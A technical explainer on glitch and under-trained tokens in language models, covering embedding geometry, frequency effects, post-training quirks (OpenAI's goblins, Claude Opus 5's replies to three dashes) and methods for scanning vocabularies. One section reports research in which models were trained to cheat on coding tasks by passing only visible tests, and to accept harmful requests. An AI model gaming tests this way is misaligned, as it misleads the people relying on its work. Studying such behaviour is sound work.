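| GPT-J | separate | 0.06 | 1.00 | 17 |

GPT-J is the easy case to explain. Its anomalous tokens got no input gradient, so their vectors ended up short. Trained vectors point in many directions and roughly average out, so the centre is near the origin, and so are the short vectors. We can't tell from the distances alone whether weight decay shrank these vectors or they were always that short.

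The two GPT-2 models are harder to explain. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that most anomalous tokens had stayed very close to their starting values, and that the two models might have started from different values. But GPT-2's embeddings are tied, meaning the input and output layers share them, so training updated these vectors through the output layer at every step, and they probably moved away from their starting values. Those values could still matter indirectly, since they determine how different the absent tokens were before the drift began.

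Distance from the centre also depends on where training moved all the other tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the tokens nearest the centre are very common ones, such as " It", " That" and " been", which fits the pattern of longer vectors for rarer tokens. GPT-2 small does not fit this pattern, at least for the anomalous tokens. Its farthest tokens include "soDeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity", which look like rare fragments of web-shop code, so rare and absent tokens may have ended up at opposite extremes. The derivation does not predict which pattern a given model will follow. Saved copies of each model from different points in its training would show when the two diverged, and Rumbelow and Watkins named these as the obvious next thing to study.

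Within each model, the anomalous tokens lie at nearly the same distance from the centre. The 21 tokens nearest the centre of GPT-2 small are all between 1.530 and 1.537 from it, and the 20 farthest in GPT-2 XL are all between 3.321 and 3.340. We would expect this if training affected them all in the same way. But the tokens could still be in different places, because random vectors of equal length would also lie at nearly equal distances from the centre. The angles between them would show whether they are close together.

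Rumbelow and Watkins proposed that tokens closer to the centre are harder to repeat. Three models are far too few to test this, especially as GPT-2 XL is also more than ten times the size of GPT-2 small. The spacing between the anomalous tokens seems more promising to measure, since a model can copy a token only if it can distinguish it from the others.

One part of the 2023 story needs no facts about training at all. Rumbelow and Watkins found that the same odd tokens turned up as close neighbours of almost everything, and a reader pointed out that this is a known effect called hubness. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. By Pythagoras, two typical tokens in GPT-2 small, each 3.39 from the centre, are then about 4.8 apart. A typical token and an anomalous one are only about 3.7 apart, because

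$$\sqrt{3.39^2 + 1.53^2} \approx 3.7$$

So a token near the centre is closer to nearly every other token than those tokens are to each other, regardless of why it is there. The same calculation for GPT-2 XL gives 2.6 for two typical tokens and 3.8 for a typical token and an anomalous one. Someone who had done this calculation only for GPT-2 XL might not have noticed anything.

Hubness explains how the tokens came to light. It does not explain why models fail on them.

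### Why the model answers with a wrong word

A language model has no built-in check that reports an error for an unfamiliar token, as an ordinary program can for an unknown code. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, and these operations work on any vector, trained or not. Most models also rescale vectors to a standard size before a layer uses them, so a vector that weight decay has shrunk almost to zero can still enter the calculation at close to normal size, pointing in the arbitrary direction it started with.

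The last step, the probability formula, always produces probabilities that add up to 1, and the vocabulary has no entry for "unreadable input". Suppose an untrained vector leads to a final vector that gives "distribute" a score of 9, the next best word a score of 6 and everything else much less. The formula then gives "distribute" a probability of about 95 percent. This result depends only on the gaps between scores and does not depend on whether the input vector was ever trained. The input vector is fixed once training ends, which is why a model can make the same substitution every time.

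The rest of the prompt still has its usual effect, so when asked to repeat a string, the model produces a short piece of text in quotation marks, as it has learned to do. Post-training can teach a model to respond that it doesn't recognise a string, but only if the vector contains some sign that the string is unfamiliar.

Training can also make it harder for a model to output tokens that were absent from its training data. Land and Bartolo suggest that a model can learn to include a constant component in its final vectors, matched to the direction these tokens share, which gives them all very low scores. This helps during training, when these tokens are never correct, but it also lowers a token's score when a user asks for it. A model could therefore read an anomalous token correctly and still be unable to write it.

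### From absent to rare

A token that occurs occasionally gets pulls as well as pushes. If *h* were always the same, the two would balance when the model's probability for the token equalled its actual frequency. A token that makes up one ten-millionth of the text gets one pull of almost full strength for every ten million pushes of about one ten-millionth each. The model has to learn what the token means from those few pulls and from the few times it reads the token.

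The effect of training should therefore change gradually with a token's frequency, with no sharp line between trained and untrained tokens. Land and Bartolo found this pattern in OLMo, whose training text is public. They compared the number of times each token appeared in the first pass through the data with the length of its input vector, and with the distance of its output vector from those of known unused tokens. Both measures followed the count closely over ten orders of magnitude, which is why they work well for finding under-trained tokens.

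Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested which part of the training signal does the damage. They trained a small six-layer model on Wikipedia articles and treated the least frequent 20 percent of the vocabulary as rare. They split each rare token's gradient into three parts:

- a pull towards contexts where the token is the right answer
- a push away from contexts where the right answer is a common token
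- a push away from contexts where the right answer is another rare token

They then switched off one push at a time and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. For rare tokens, perplexity was 814 with ordinary training and 645 without the push from other rare tokens. Without the push from common tokens, it was almost ten times lower still. In a larger test, a method that mainly weakened this push for the rarest tokens cut their perplexity from 439 to 75, while perplexity for the whole vocabulary stayed at 15.51. The number of different rare tokens in the model's generated text also rose from 91 to 345, compared with 300 in the human-written text.

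These experiments are part of a longer dispute about why embeddings crowd together. Gao and colleagues had found that almost all pairs of word vectors in a translation model pointed in broadly similar directions, forming a narrow cone, and called this representation degeneration. They attributed it to the way training pushes rare words, and proved that under certain conditions a rare word's best position is close to that of a word that never appears. In 2021 Biś and colleagues showed that the cone is mostly a shift of the whole set of vectors. When the average vector is subtracted from each one, the resulting vectors point almost evenly in all directions. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk then traced the shift to the Adam optimizer, because the pushes and pulls cancel without it.

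The shift does little harm to predictions. Adding the same vector *c* to every output embedding changes every score by *h* · *c*, and the probability formula cancels the change. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's results support this. Removing the shift from the small model raised the correlation between its word vectors and human ratings of similarity from 0.05 to 0.57, but lowered the test loss only from 3.03 to 2.97. In models of 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, removing the shift made the loss slightly worse with the usual amount of training data and left the loss about the same with four times as much. The shift may matter more for training stability. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) links it to scores that grow out of control during training, although its experiments were also small.

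A narrow cone is therefore a poor sign of trouble. A tester needs to know whether a particular token's vector holds enough information to distinguish that token from the rest.

### Accuracy and frequency

A model's accuracy can also depend on how common a fact, an answer or a task was in training, even when all the tokens are familiar. *NanoKnow* (2026) used nanochat, a small model with public training data, and counted the training documents that supported the answer to each quiz question. The model was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers had more than 50 supporting documents as on those with 1 to 5.

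*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) argued that models trained to predict text should do better when the correct output is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. One task was to swap each "a" or "the" with a neighbouring word. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were most accurate when the correct output was grammatical.

Training for reasoning weakened this effect but did not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o1 on a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. o1 decoded 92 percent of messages correctly when the answer was highly probable text and 47 percent when the answer was very improbable. On most tasks, it did almost equally well on common and rare versions, such as making acronyms from the first or the second letters of words, though it used far more reasoning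 tokens for the second-letter acronyms. But a test that is too easy can hide a weakness on rare tasks. When the researchers made sorting harder by choosing only words that begin with *i*, o1 did better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

Newer results show that rarity matters much more for some kinds of knowledge than others. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested whether ten models, including Gemma 4, gave a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one that differed in one point of grammar. They built the same kinds of sentence pairs from common words, with a median frequency of about 11 per million, and from very rare ones, at about one per 14 million. The rare words made the sentences much less probable, but accuracy in the seven base models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Accuracy on agreement between words, as in "this book" and "these books", hardly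 fell. It fell more where the model had to know something about the particular word, such as that someone can be "lauded" but not "toiled", or that a bhikkhuni is a woman. A tokeniser usually cuts such words into several familiar pieces, so the study tests rare combinations of tokens and doesn't show that models cope equally well with rare tokens.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports a far larger gap. The best models solved all 80 of its programming problems in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2 percent in any of five obscure languages, even with the language's documentation in the prompt. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which now have successors. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the inventors of these languages deliberately made them hard to use. Rarity also doesn't explain why the best score was higher in Befunge-98 (11.2 percent) than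 in Brainfuck (6.2 percent), which has over 20 times as many public code repositories.

A model's size also affects how often it must see something to learn it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified network that can hold only a fixed number of features and keeps those with the highest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of a task multiplied by the feature's importance to that task. Suppose a common task makes up 90 percent of the data and a rare one 10 percent, and each has three features with importance 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The common task's features have utilities of 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, while the rare task's best feature has only 0.06. A network with room for three features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains, but a network with room for four starts to learn it.

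Huang and colleagues also watched this happen during training. They withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then reintroduced it in a single batch. Small networks learned some of the task, but updates for common tasks overwrote it before the rare task next appeared. Larger networks kept what they had learned and built on it. The researchers found the same pattern when they mixed invented tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. This may partly explain why Land and Bartolo confirmed fewer under-trained tokens in the larger versions of Gemma and Llama 3 than in the smaller versions with the same vocabulary.

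The amount of other text matters as well. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared how models trained on 10 million and 100 million words handled words that occurred equally often in both training sets. The models trained on more text did better, even though these words made up only a tenth as large a share of their training data. Better knowledge of the surrounding language probably lets a model learn more from each occurrence. So no fixed number of occurrences can mark a token as safe in every model.

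## Side effects of post-training, and how to tell the causes apart

Some odd behaviour appears on text made entirely of common tokens, and the vocabulary does not explain it. In two cases that became widely known in 2026, OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered a message of three dashes with essays and short stories. Checking every token in the models' vocabularies would not have revealed either behaviour.

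### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had started to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI first looked into this in November 2025, when users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to add the word to their check of verbal tics. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which the company did not find especially alarming.

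The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found most of them in responses that used ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this personality, which added a system prompt describing the model as a playful and unapologetically nerdy mentor. It accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, which made goblins about 78 times as frequent per response with the personality as without it. The prompt explains some of the difference, since it asked for playful language.

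OpenAI traced much of the rest to a reward. In reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, the model writes several answers to a task, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more probable. One of OpenAI's scores was meant to encourage the Nerdy style, but it also unintentionally rewarded mentions of goblins and gremlins. The company compared answers to the same task with and without these words, and in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, this score was higher on average for the answers that contained them.

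The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But a model uses the same parameters with and without a given prompt, so an adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. OpenAI tracked both settings during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, though from a much lower level without the prompt. This fits the explanation well, but repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would test it more firmly.

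The habit could then persist without the reward. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for further fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample conversations. Once the reward had made goblins more common, more of these samples mentioned them, and the next model learned the habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

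OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to avoid mentioning goblins to the prompt for Codex, its coding assistant.

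All of this happened on ordinary inputs. A single "little goblin" in an answer isn't a mistake, so a test that marks answers right or wrong would not have caught the pattern. OpenAI caught it by counting words over a very large number of conversations and comparing the counts between model versions and between personalities. The first count included "goblin" only because one person had asked to include it.

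### How far a trained habit spreads

A reward can thus change a model's behaviour outside the condition it was meant for. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when this happens. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to show one of four habits:

- using the word "goblin" in every answer
- giving shorter reasoning
- flattering the user
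- cheating on coding tasks by satisfying only the visible tests

For each habit, they trained each model 15 separate times, with a different system prompt each time. They then measured how often each of the 120 resulting models showed its habit under the other prompts.

They call the result narrowness:

$$\Delta = B_{\text{training prompt}} - \text{average of } B_{\text{other prompts}}$$

Here *B* is the rate at which the model shows the habit. If "goblin" appears in 90 percent of a model's answers under its training prompt and in 30 percent under the others, the narrowness score is 60 points. A score near zero means the habit appears about equally often under the training prompt and the others.

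Goblins learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." also appeared under most other prompts, while goblins learned under some more unusual prompts did not spread. Zhao and colleagues think that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every prompt. The effects of training should therefore spread further when it changes the default persona than when it changes a persona very different from the default.

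To measure the distance, they ran 10,000 web passages through each untrained model under each prompt, averaged the model's internal vectors at the last input token, and compared the averages with those for the default setting. Habits trained under more distant prompts tended to spread less, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. Distance therefore accounts for roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama, so testers can use it to identify riskier prompts but not to conclude that a prompt is safe.

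An intervention gives stronger evidence. Before teaching the habits, the researchers trained a model to give its default answers under a playful persona, which reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then taught the habits under that persona, narrowness fell from 61.9 to 51.3 for the goblin habit and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating. Distance therefore seems to affect narrowness, though most of the goblin habit still stayed confined to its prompt.

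These experiments differ importantly from OpenAI's case because Zhao and colleagues trained on examples that always contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's reward only tended to favour goblins. The two groups also measured spread differently. Suppose training raises the goblin rate from 1 to 10 percent under one prompt and from 0.01 to 0.1 percent everywhere else. The habit has spread completely by OpenAI's measure, because both rates rose tenfold, but it has hardly spread by the narrowness measure, because the two rates are almost 10 percentage points apart. A developer with hundreds of millions of users should probably look at both measures.

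Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to contain a habit by penalizing the model during training whenever its answers under a chosen reference persona drifted from what they had been. In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, this reduced cheating from 42–55 percent to at most 0.2 percent under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

An instruction in the system prompt is a weaker remedy. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests without a system prompt, it accepted all of them. Adding a system prompt that explicitly told it to refuse lowered the acceptance rate to 26.2 percent, but the original model had accepted none. OpenAI's instruction to Codex may likewise not have removed every mention of goblins.

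### Claude Opus 5 and the three dashes

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. On 27 July, Twitter users began posting its strange replies to messages that contained little more than a row of dashes. The next day, the hobbyist blog Austin's Nerdy Things published a study based on 649 calls to the model through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 through Anthropic's API. Opus 5 itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis. An OpenAI model then checked the statistics, and the blogger dropped two findings as a result. The raw replies are public.

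The blogger first suspected that the model would do this with any meaningless message. A set of 72 calls ruled that out.

| Message | Average length of reply, in tokens |
|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 |
| ten dashes | 1,399 |
| `---` | 1,326 |
| `___` | 666 |
| `===` | 464 |
| `***` | 254 |
| `<hr>`, `...`, `1.`, `>` and two others | 84 to 223 |
| `--` | 96 |
| `-` | 91 |
| `hi` | 34 |

The model correctly said that the message looked empty when it received one or two dashes, but it often wrote a whole document when it received three. The blogger concluded that the trigger was valid Markdown, a notation for formatting text in which `##` starts a heading and three dashes draw a line across the page. This rule doesn't quite fit the table, because a lone `===` produced long replies despite having no special meaning in Markdown, while `1.` and `>`, which start a list and a quotation, did not. The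 trigger may be better described as marks that head or divide a document.

The order within the table means little because each average rests on only about five replies (72 calls over fifteen messages). A single reply of 4,867 tokens, the length of the longest one mentioned earlier, would raise an average by almost 1,000 tokens. The gap between 1,326 and 96 is more convincing because later, larger runs also produced documents in response to three dashes.

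Some replies began in the middle of a word or sentence, which suggested a fault in the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. A commenter on *Edward James Young's Shortform* pointed out that these markers normally keep an assistant from continuing the user's message the way a base model would. If the service had mishandled the markers, parts of the template that contains them might have leaked into the replies.

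The blogger tested this with a message that imitated the top of a web page's source file: three dashes, then "layout: post" on the next line. The replies began with "_id:", then "_title:" and "_categories:", extending the user's last word, "post", into "post_id", "post_title" and "post_categories". Leaked template text could not have fitted the word the user happened to type, so the blogger dropped the idea.

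An unfinished word did not by itself make the model continue the text. When the message was "The quick brown fo", all 12 replies said that it seemed to have been cut off. When a similar break came inside a document heading, as in "title: The Carto", the model continued the title. It seems to have used the formatting to distinguish a message from a file.

A model's explanation of its own odd behaviour is a hypothesis to test like any other, and the blogger also tested one from Opus 5. When the blogger sent the unfinished title "The Cartographer of", 10 of 12 completions contained a word for something absent, such as "Vanished". Opus 5's explanation was that it might be following the conventions of literary fiction. If so, a story heading should have produced more such words for other professions, and a survey-log heading should have removed them for the cartographer. But "The Blacksmith of"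 got such a word in 2 of 12 runs under every heading, and "The Cartographer of" kept getting them even under a survey-log heading. The blogger withdrew four further ideas, including two more of the model's statements about itself.

Twice, the model confused speakers in the other direction. It wrote a message from an imaginary user, broke it off mid-sentence, and then reasoned about it as though a real user had sent it. In one of these replies, it invented someone learning to make mooncakes for a grandmother and gave that person advice about the dough.

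The system prompt made the clearest difference. A prompt describing a chat with a user reduced the documents from at least 7 in 12 replies to none in 24. If the prompt had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in ten thousand comparisons. However, a failure rate of several percent could still produce 24 clean replies.

The evidence on reasoning is less clear. In a first test with four runs per setting, letting the model think at length before answering seemed to fix the problem. In later runs without a system prompt, the model produced documents 10 times out of 12 even though it could think first. The short prompt "You are a helpful assistant." did not help by itself either, but combining it with reasoning reduced the count to 1 of 12. Perhaps the model needs both some sign that it is in a conversation and a chance to consider whether the message is complete.

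Some of the oddities probably came from software other than the model. About 11 percent of the 720 calls to Anthropic's API ended in a refusal, usually with little or no visible text. The title "Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" produced a refusal in all 12 runs, but removing the number or replacing the cartographer with a blacksmith eliminated the refusals. The service counted dozens of tokens for replies that showed the user almost nothing, so the model had written something and a separate filter had apparently withheld it. A tester who sees only the final text could easily attribute these refusals to the model.

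### Failed reproductions and Anthropic's response

Many users couldn't reproduce the effect. In the comments on *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, one reader succeeded only after someone told him he had used the wrong kind of dash. Another tried several accounts with the same subscription and concluded that some could not produce it, perhaps because Anthropic sent their requests to a differently configured system. A failed attempt on a public website is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fault.

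The model's memory of past conversations also mattered. *What Claude Saw Below* describes several hundred replies to "see the below" and its variants. Many people with memory switched on could not trigger the effect, but the essay's author could, and the replies he got were full of details about his family, colleagues and research. Some readers suspected that Anthropic was leaking other people's conversations. This is very unlikely, because the invented users wrote in Claude's own style and details from the author's life could not have come from a stranger's chat. The model probably wrote these messages itself, which it could do because it had seen many user messages in training.

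Anthropic had made no public comment when that essay appeared. Its author found the effect hard to trigger in Opus 5 after 2 August, possibly because the company had changed something, although the older Opus 4.8 still produced it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released with the model, says staff had seen "occasional 'glitchy' sequences", often with a temporary change of language. This description does not cover documents written in reply to punctuation. The card also reports loops in which the model kept reconsidering its answer. One reply in the hobbyist study looks like an example. The model drafted the right response within 1,500 characters, then wrote "Done." 27 times, among other things, before giving it.

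The evidence suggests that Opus 5 mistook whose turn it was to write, though Tang and colleagues list the case among glitch tokens. Several unrelated strings caused the effect, and a sentence in the system prompt stopped it even though the message stayed the same. The model also built on the last word of the user's text, which it could not have done if the tokens had meant nothing to it.

It is unclear why Opus 5 was so prone to this. Someone on the forum suggested that Anthropic had trained it to predict users' messages as well as its own replies. Alternatively, post-training may have included too few conversations with an unfinished message and no system prompt. Both causes would produce much the same replies, so outsiders cannot tell them apart without the base model or the training data.

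### One glitch token, different answers

Post-training can also change what a model does with a token it never learned. In February 2023, code-davinci-002, the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, often produced both "distribute" and "disperse" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". Text-davinci-002, an assistant built on it, reliably answered "disperse", while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT reliably answered "distribute". Assistants outside the GPT-3.5 series behaved quite differently.

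The username was probably as rare in the post-training data as in the pretraining data, so the token's input embedding should have stayed almost the same in all of these models. The layers that turn the embedding into an answer did change. Because the base model already gave both words a reasonable probability, a small change is enough to determine which one the model outputs.

The fixed answers therefore work as a rough fingerprint. Someone who doesn't know which model a service runs can ask it to repeat a few glitch tokens and compare the answers with those of known models. A match suggests a shared base model or even the same assistant. However, the 2023 observation was reported without counts, and a developer can erase the fingerprint by patching the token or changing the vocabulary.

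### A diagnostic procedure

A tester can narrow down the cause of a strange reply by changing one thing at a time and counting how often the behaviour returns. It helps to choose the number of runs beforehand, because replies to the same message can vary as much as they did with Opus 5. No single input triggers a habit like the goblins, so the tester has to compare rates measured over many different requests.

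A tester can first try splitting the same text into different tokens. With an open model, this can be done by supplying the token numbers directly. Tang and colleagues tried this with the glitch tokens of three models. Replacing each token with the two pieces BPE had merged to form it fixed 38 to 44 percent of them, while searching for the best split for each token fixed 85 to 89 percent. If one alternative split doesn't help, the original split may still be the cause, so a tester should try several. About 5 percent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8 can't be split differently because they are single bytes or similarly short units.

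It is better not to split a token by deleting its merge rule from the tokeniser. When Tang and colleagues deleted the rule that forms "rastructure", the tokeniser could no longer build "Infrastructure" as one token, and the model began to fail on that word too. With a closed model, the nearest substitute is to add a space or change a capital letter, but this gives weaker evidence because it also changes the text.

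If splitting the same text into different tokens fixes the problem, the original tokens were part of the cause, but they were not necessarily under-trained. Jang and colleagues found in 2024 that a different split usually improved results on partial-character pairs, even though the tokens in those pairs were comparatively well trained. Inspecting the tokens' vectors helps to show whether under-training is the cause.

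When making a comparison with a base model, the tester should first show the base model a few examples of the task, as Rumbelow and Watkins did with copying. Faults in turn-taking have no direct equivalent in a base model, which is supposed to continue whatever text it gets, so writing a document in reply to three dashes would be normal behaviour for it.

| Step | If the behaviour stops or changes | If it stays the same |
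|---|---|---|
| Re-cut the string into several other token sequences | The original token, or its combination with a neighbour, contributes to the fault | The string's tokens are probably not the cause, unless no other split exists or the task is hard anyway, like counting letters |
| Inspect the token's input and output vectors, and compare them with those of tokens known to be unused | A close match to the unused tokens suggests under-training, which a repetition test can confirm | Vectors like those of common tokens make under-training unlikely and point to a rare combination, the format or post-training |
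| Change the surrounding format, for example by putting the string in the middle of a sentence or a block of code | The model is reacting to where the string stands or what kind of text it seems to be | The token itself or a general habit is more likely |
| Add a system prompt that describes the conversation, or remove the existing one | The fault depends on the situation or on a persona, and tests must include the prompt that real users will get | The cause does not depend on this prompt, though a different prompt might still matter |
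| Give the same task to the base model, with examples | If the base model copes, post-training probably introduced the fault | If the base model also fails, the cause is probably older than post-training |
| Run the same requests on an earlier version of the assistant | If the earlier version copes, look for changes in the training data, rewards, tokeniser or surrounding software | If both fail, look for something they share, including answers from the old model in the new one's training data |

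An outsider testing a closed model can usually complete only the third and fourth steps, and the last one only while the developer still offers the older version. Those steps were enough to show that the Opus 5 effect depended on the system prompt, but they would not have identified the reward behind OpenAI's goblins, which only the company could inspect.

A single reply can have more than one cause. The base model already failed on " SolidGoldMagikarp", so the fault began before post-training, but the change from "disperse" to "distribute" came later. A tester should therefore keep separate records of whether the model failed and what it said. If a new version gives a different wrong word, the developer may have changed the post-training without repairing the token.

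## Checking a whole vocabulary for glitch tokens

A vocabulary is a finite list, so a tester can check every entry on it. For rare tokens, this works far better than running a large sample of ordinary prompts. Suppose a glitch token makes up one in a billion of the tokens a model receives in use. A test of 100,000 prompts with 200 tokens each contains 20 million tokens, and the chance that the glitch token is among them is

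$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{20{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.02$$

or about 2 percent. The tester would need about 15 million such prompts to raise the chance to 95 percent, and probably more in practice, because the formula treats every token as an independent draw. Rare strings tend to come in bursts (a document that mentions a username once often mentions it again), so they turn up in fewer prompts than their overall frequency suggests. Llama 3.1's vocabulary, on the other hand, has 128,256 entries, and one short prompt for each covers them all.

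Sampling also helps little when there are many rare tokens. If a model had 500 glitch tokens this rare, the 20 million tokens would contain about ten of them. The tester would notice a few odd replies but wouldn't find the other 490. A service that handled a trillion tokens a day would receive each of the 500 about a thousand times a day.

Testing every vocabulary entry covers all the tokens, but only in one or a few of the contexts where they can occur. A model that copies a token correctly on request may still misread it in a question or a line of code.

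### Ranking tokens by their vectors

Land and Bartolo's four-step procedure uses the model's vectors to choose which tokens to test, so only about one in 50 needs a prompt.

1. Set aside unreachable entries, which do not survive conversion to text and back, and entries that contain only part of a character. Neither kind fits into an automatically built prompt.
2. Compute an indicator of under-training for each remaining entry from its vector.
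3. Prompt the model to produce each of the 2 percent of entries that look most suspicious.
4. Confirm an entry as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1 percent or more.

The indicator depends on whether the embeddings are tied. If they are separate, it is the length of the input vector *x*, since weight decay shrinks the vectors of tokens that never appear:

$$\lVert x_i \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k x_{i,k}^2}$$

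Shorter vectors are more suspicious. If the embeddings are tied, the indicator uses the direction that absent tokens come to share during training. The tester takes a set *R* of tokens known to be unused, averages their output vectors, and measures each token's cosine distance from that average:

$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{i \in R} u_i \qquad\qquad d_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

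Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. In two dimensions, with a reference vector of (3, 4), a token at (6, 8) has a distance of 0 even though its vector is twice as long. A token at (4, 3) has a distance of 0.04, and one at (4, −3), which is perpendicular to the reference, has a distance of 1.

The reference tokens can be reserved entries, bytes that never occur in valid text, or spare rows some embedding tables have beyond the end of the vocabulary. Someone has to choose them by hand, and the choice is worth checking because models have learned some supposedly unused markers from programming guides.

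The length of the input vector also depends on how the developer applied weight decay. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use its output vectors. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply decay only to the weights used in the current step, so tokens absent from their training data keep vectors with lengths well above zero, although shorter vectors still predict under-training. Plotting all the lengths is a useful check, since most models show a separate peak near zero.

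The exact form of the output indicator matters less. Land and Bartolo tried subtracting the average vector from every token, removing the strongest direction that all the vectors share, and measuring ordinary distance, but no version was consistently better. The number of confirmed tokens stayed between 301 and 309 in Command R and varied more in Gemma 2B, from 2,889 to 3,310.

### Confirming a candidate

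The three confirmation prompts make copying as easy as possible, and they work on base models as well as assistants. The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly and shows it repeating the candidate about 20 times. The second imitates an assistant that begins its answer by quoting the phrase the user asked about. The third is the candidate written over and over.

For each prompt, the model generates three tokens at temperature 0, and the tester records the probability of the candidate *t* at each position. The score is the highest of the nine values:

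$$p_{\max}(t) = \max_{k=1,2,3} \; \max_{j=1,2,3} \; P(t \mid \text{prompt } k \text{ and the first } j-1 \text{ generated tokens})$$

This test is very strict, so a token it does not confirm can still be a glitch token. For example, the procedure does not confirm a token that has a probability of 0.1 percent in eight positions and 2 percent in the ninth, although the model would almost never write it.

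The test can also flag tokens that the model handles correctly. A model with a strong preference for English may translate a foreign word instead of copying it, which gives the original a low probability even if the model understood it. The model might also write the right string as two shorter tokens, in which case the probability of the single token could be below 1 percent.

### How much the ranking misses

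Land and Bartolo ran the confirmation prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo v1.7 to measure how many glitch tokens testing only the top 2 percent would miss.

| OLMo tokens | Tested | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 percent by input-vector length | 993 | 175 | 17.6% |
| All others | 48,582 | 16 | 0.03% |
| Total | 49,575 | 191 | 0.4% |

The shortcut found 175 of 191 tokens, a recall of 92 percent, with a fiftieth of the prompts. The paper's main table gives 178, or 93 percent, and the count ranges from 175 to 179 depending on the indicator. Recall here covers only tokens that fail the same strict test, not those that would fail only some other task.

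OLMo may also be a favourable case. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates failed, or 83 percent, so more failures almost certainly lie just below the cut-off, and the reported count is closer to a minimum. Testing further down the ranking until failures become rare would be safer than stopping at a fixed 2 percent.

Developers can use the ranking before a model is finished. Land and Bartolo recommend checking for unreachable entries as soon as the tokeniser exists, and for under-trained ones after a small trial run, while it is still easy to change the vocabulary or fix the data.

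### Other ways to search

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, noticed that the vectors of glitch tokens tend to lie close together. Their tool, GlitchHunter, links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the resulting network into clusters and tests 5 percent of the tokens in each. It discards clusters where no sampled token fails, rebuilds the network from the remaining tokens, and repeats the process until there are no more clusters to discard.

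On eight models, GlitchHunter took 41 to 124 minutes per model, compared with 237 to 644 minutes for testing every token. On average, 99 percent of the tokens it returned were glitch tokens, but it found only 63 percent of all glitch tokens. Small samples probably explain many of the misses. If 10 of the 100 tokens in a cluster are glitch tokens, a sample of five contains none of them 58 percent of the time.

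Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, examine the model's internal activity as it reads a token. They ask the model to repeat each token in a random 10 percent of the vocabulary. For each one, they record the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, and the values in the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. They compress this data to 75 numbers per token and train a classifier to separate the tokens the model failed to repeat from those it repeated correctly.

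Each remaining token then needs only one pass through the model, whereas a full test would generate a reply of about 20 tokens. Only the tokens the classifier flags get the repetition prompt. This last check removes every false alarm, so GlitchProber's design guarantees its precision of 100 percent. Its recall, which is more informative, averaged 64 percent on five models.

GlitchHunter's developers, Li and colleagues, reported a recall of 65 percent on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Zhang and colleagues also ran GlitchHunter on that model and reported 30 percent, even though it found more glitch tokens in their test (1,955 against about 1,494). Recall was lower because they classed 6,425 of the model's tokens as glitches, while Li and colleagues classed only about 2,300. Recall figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same tool and model.

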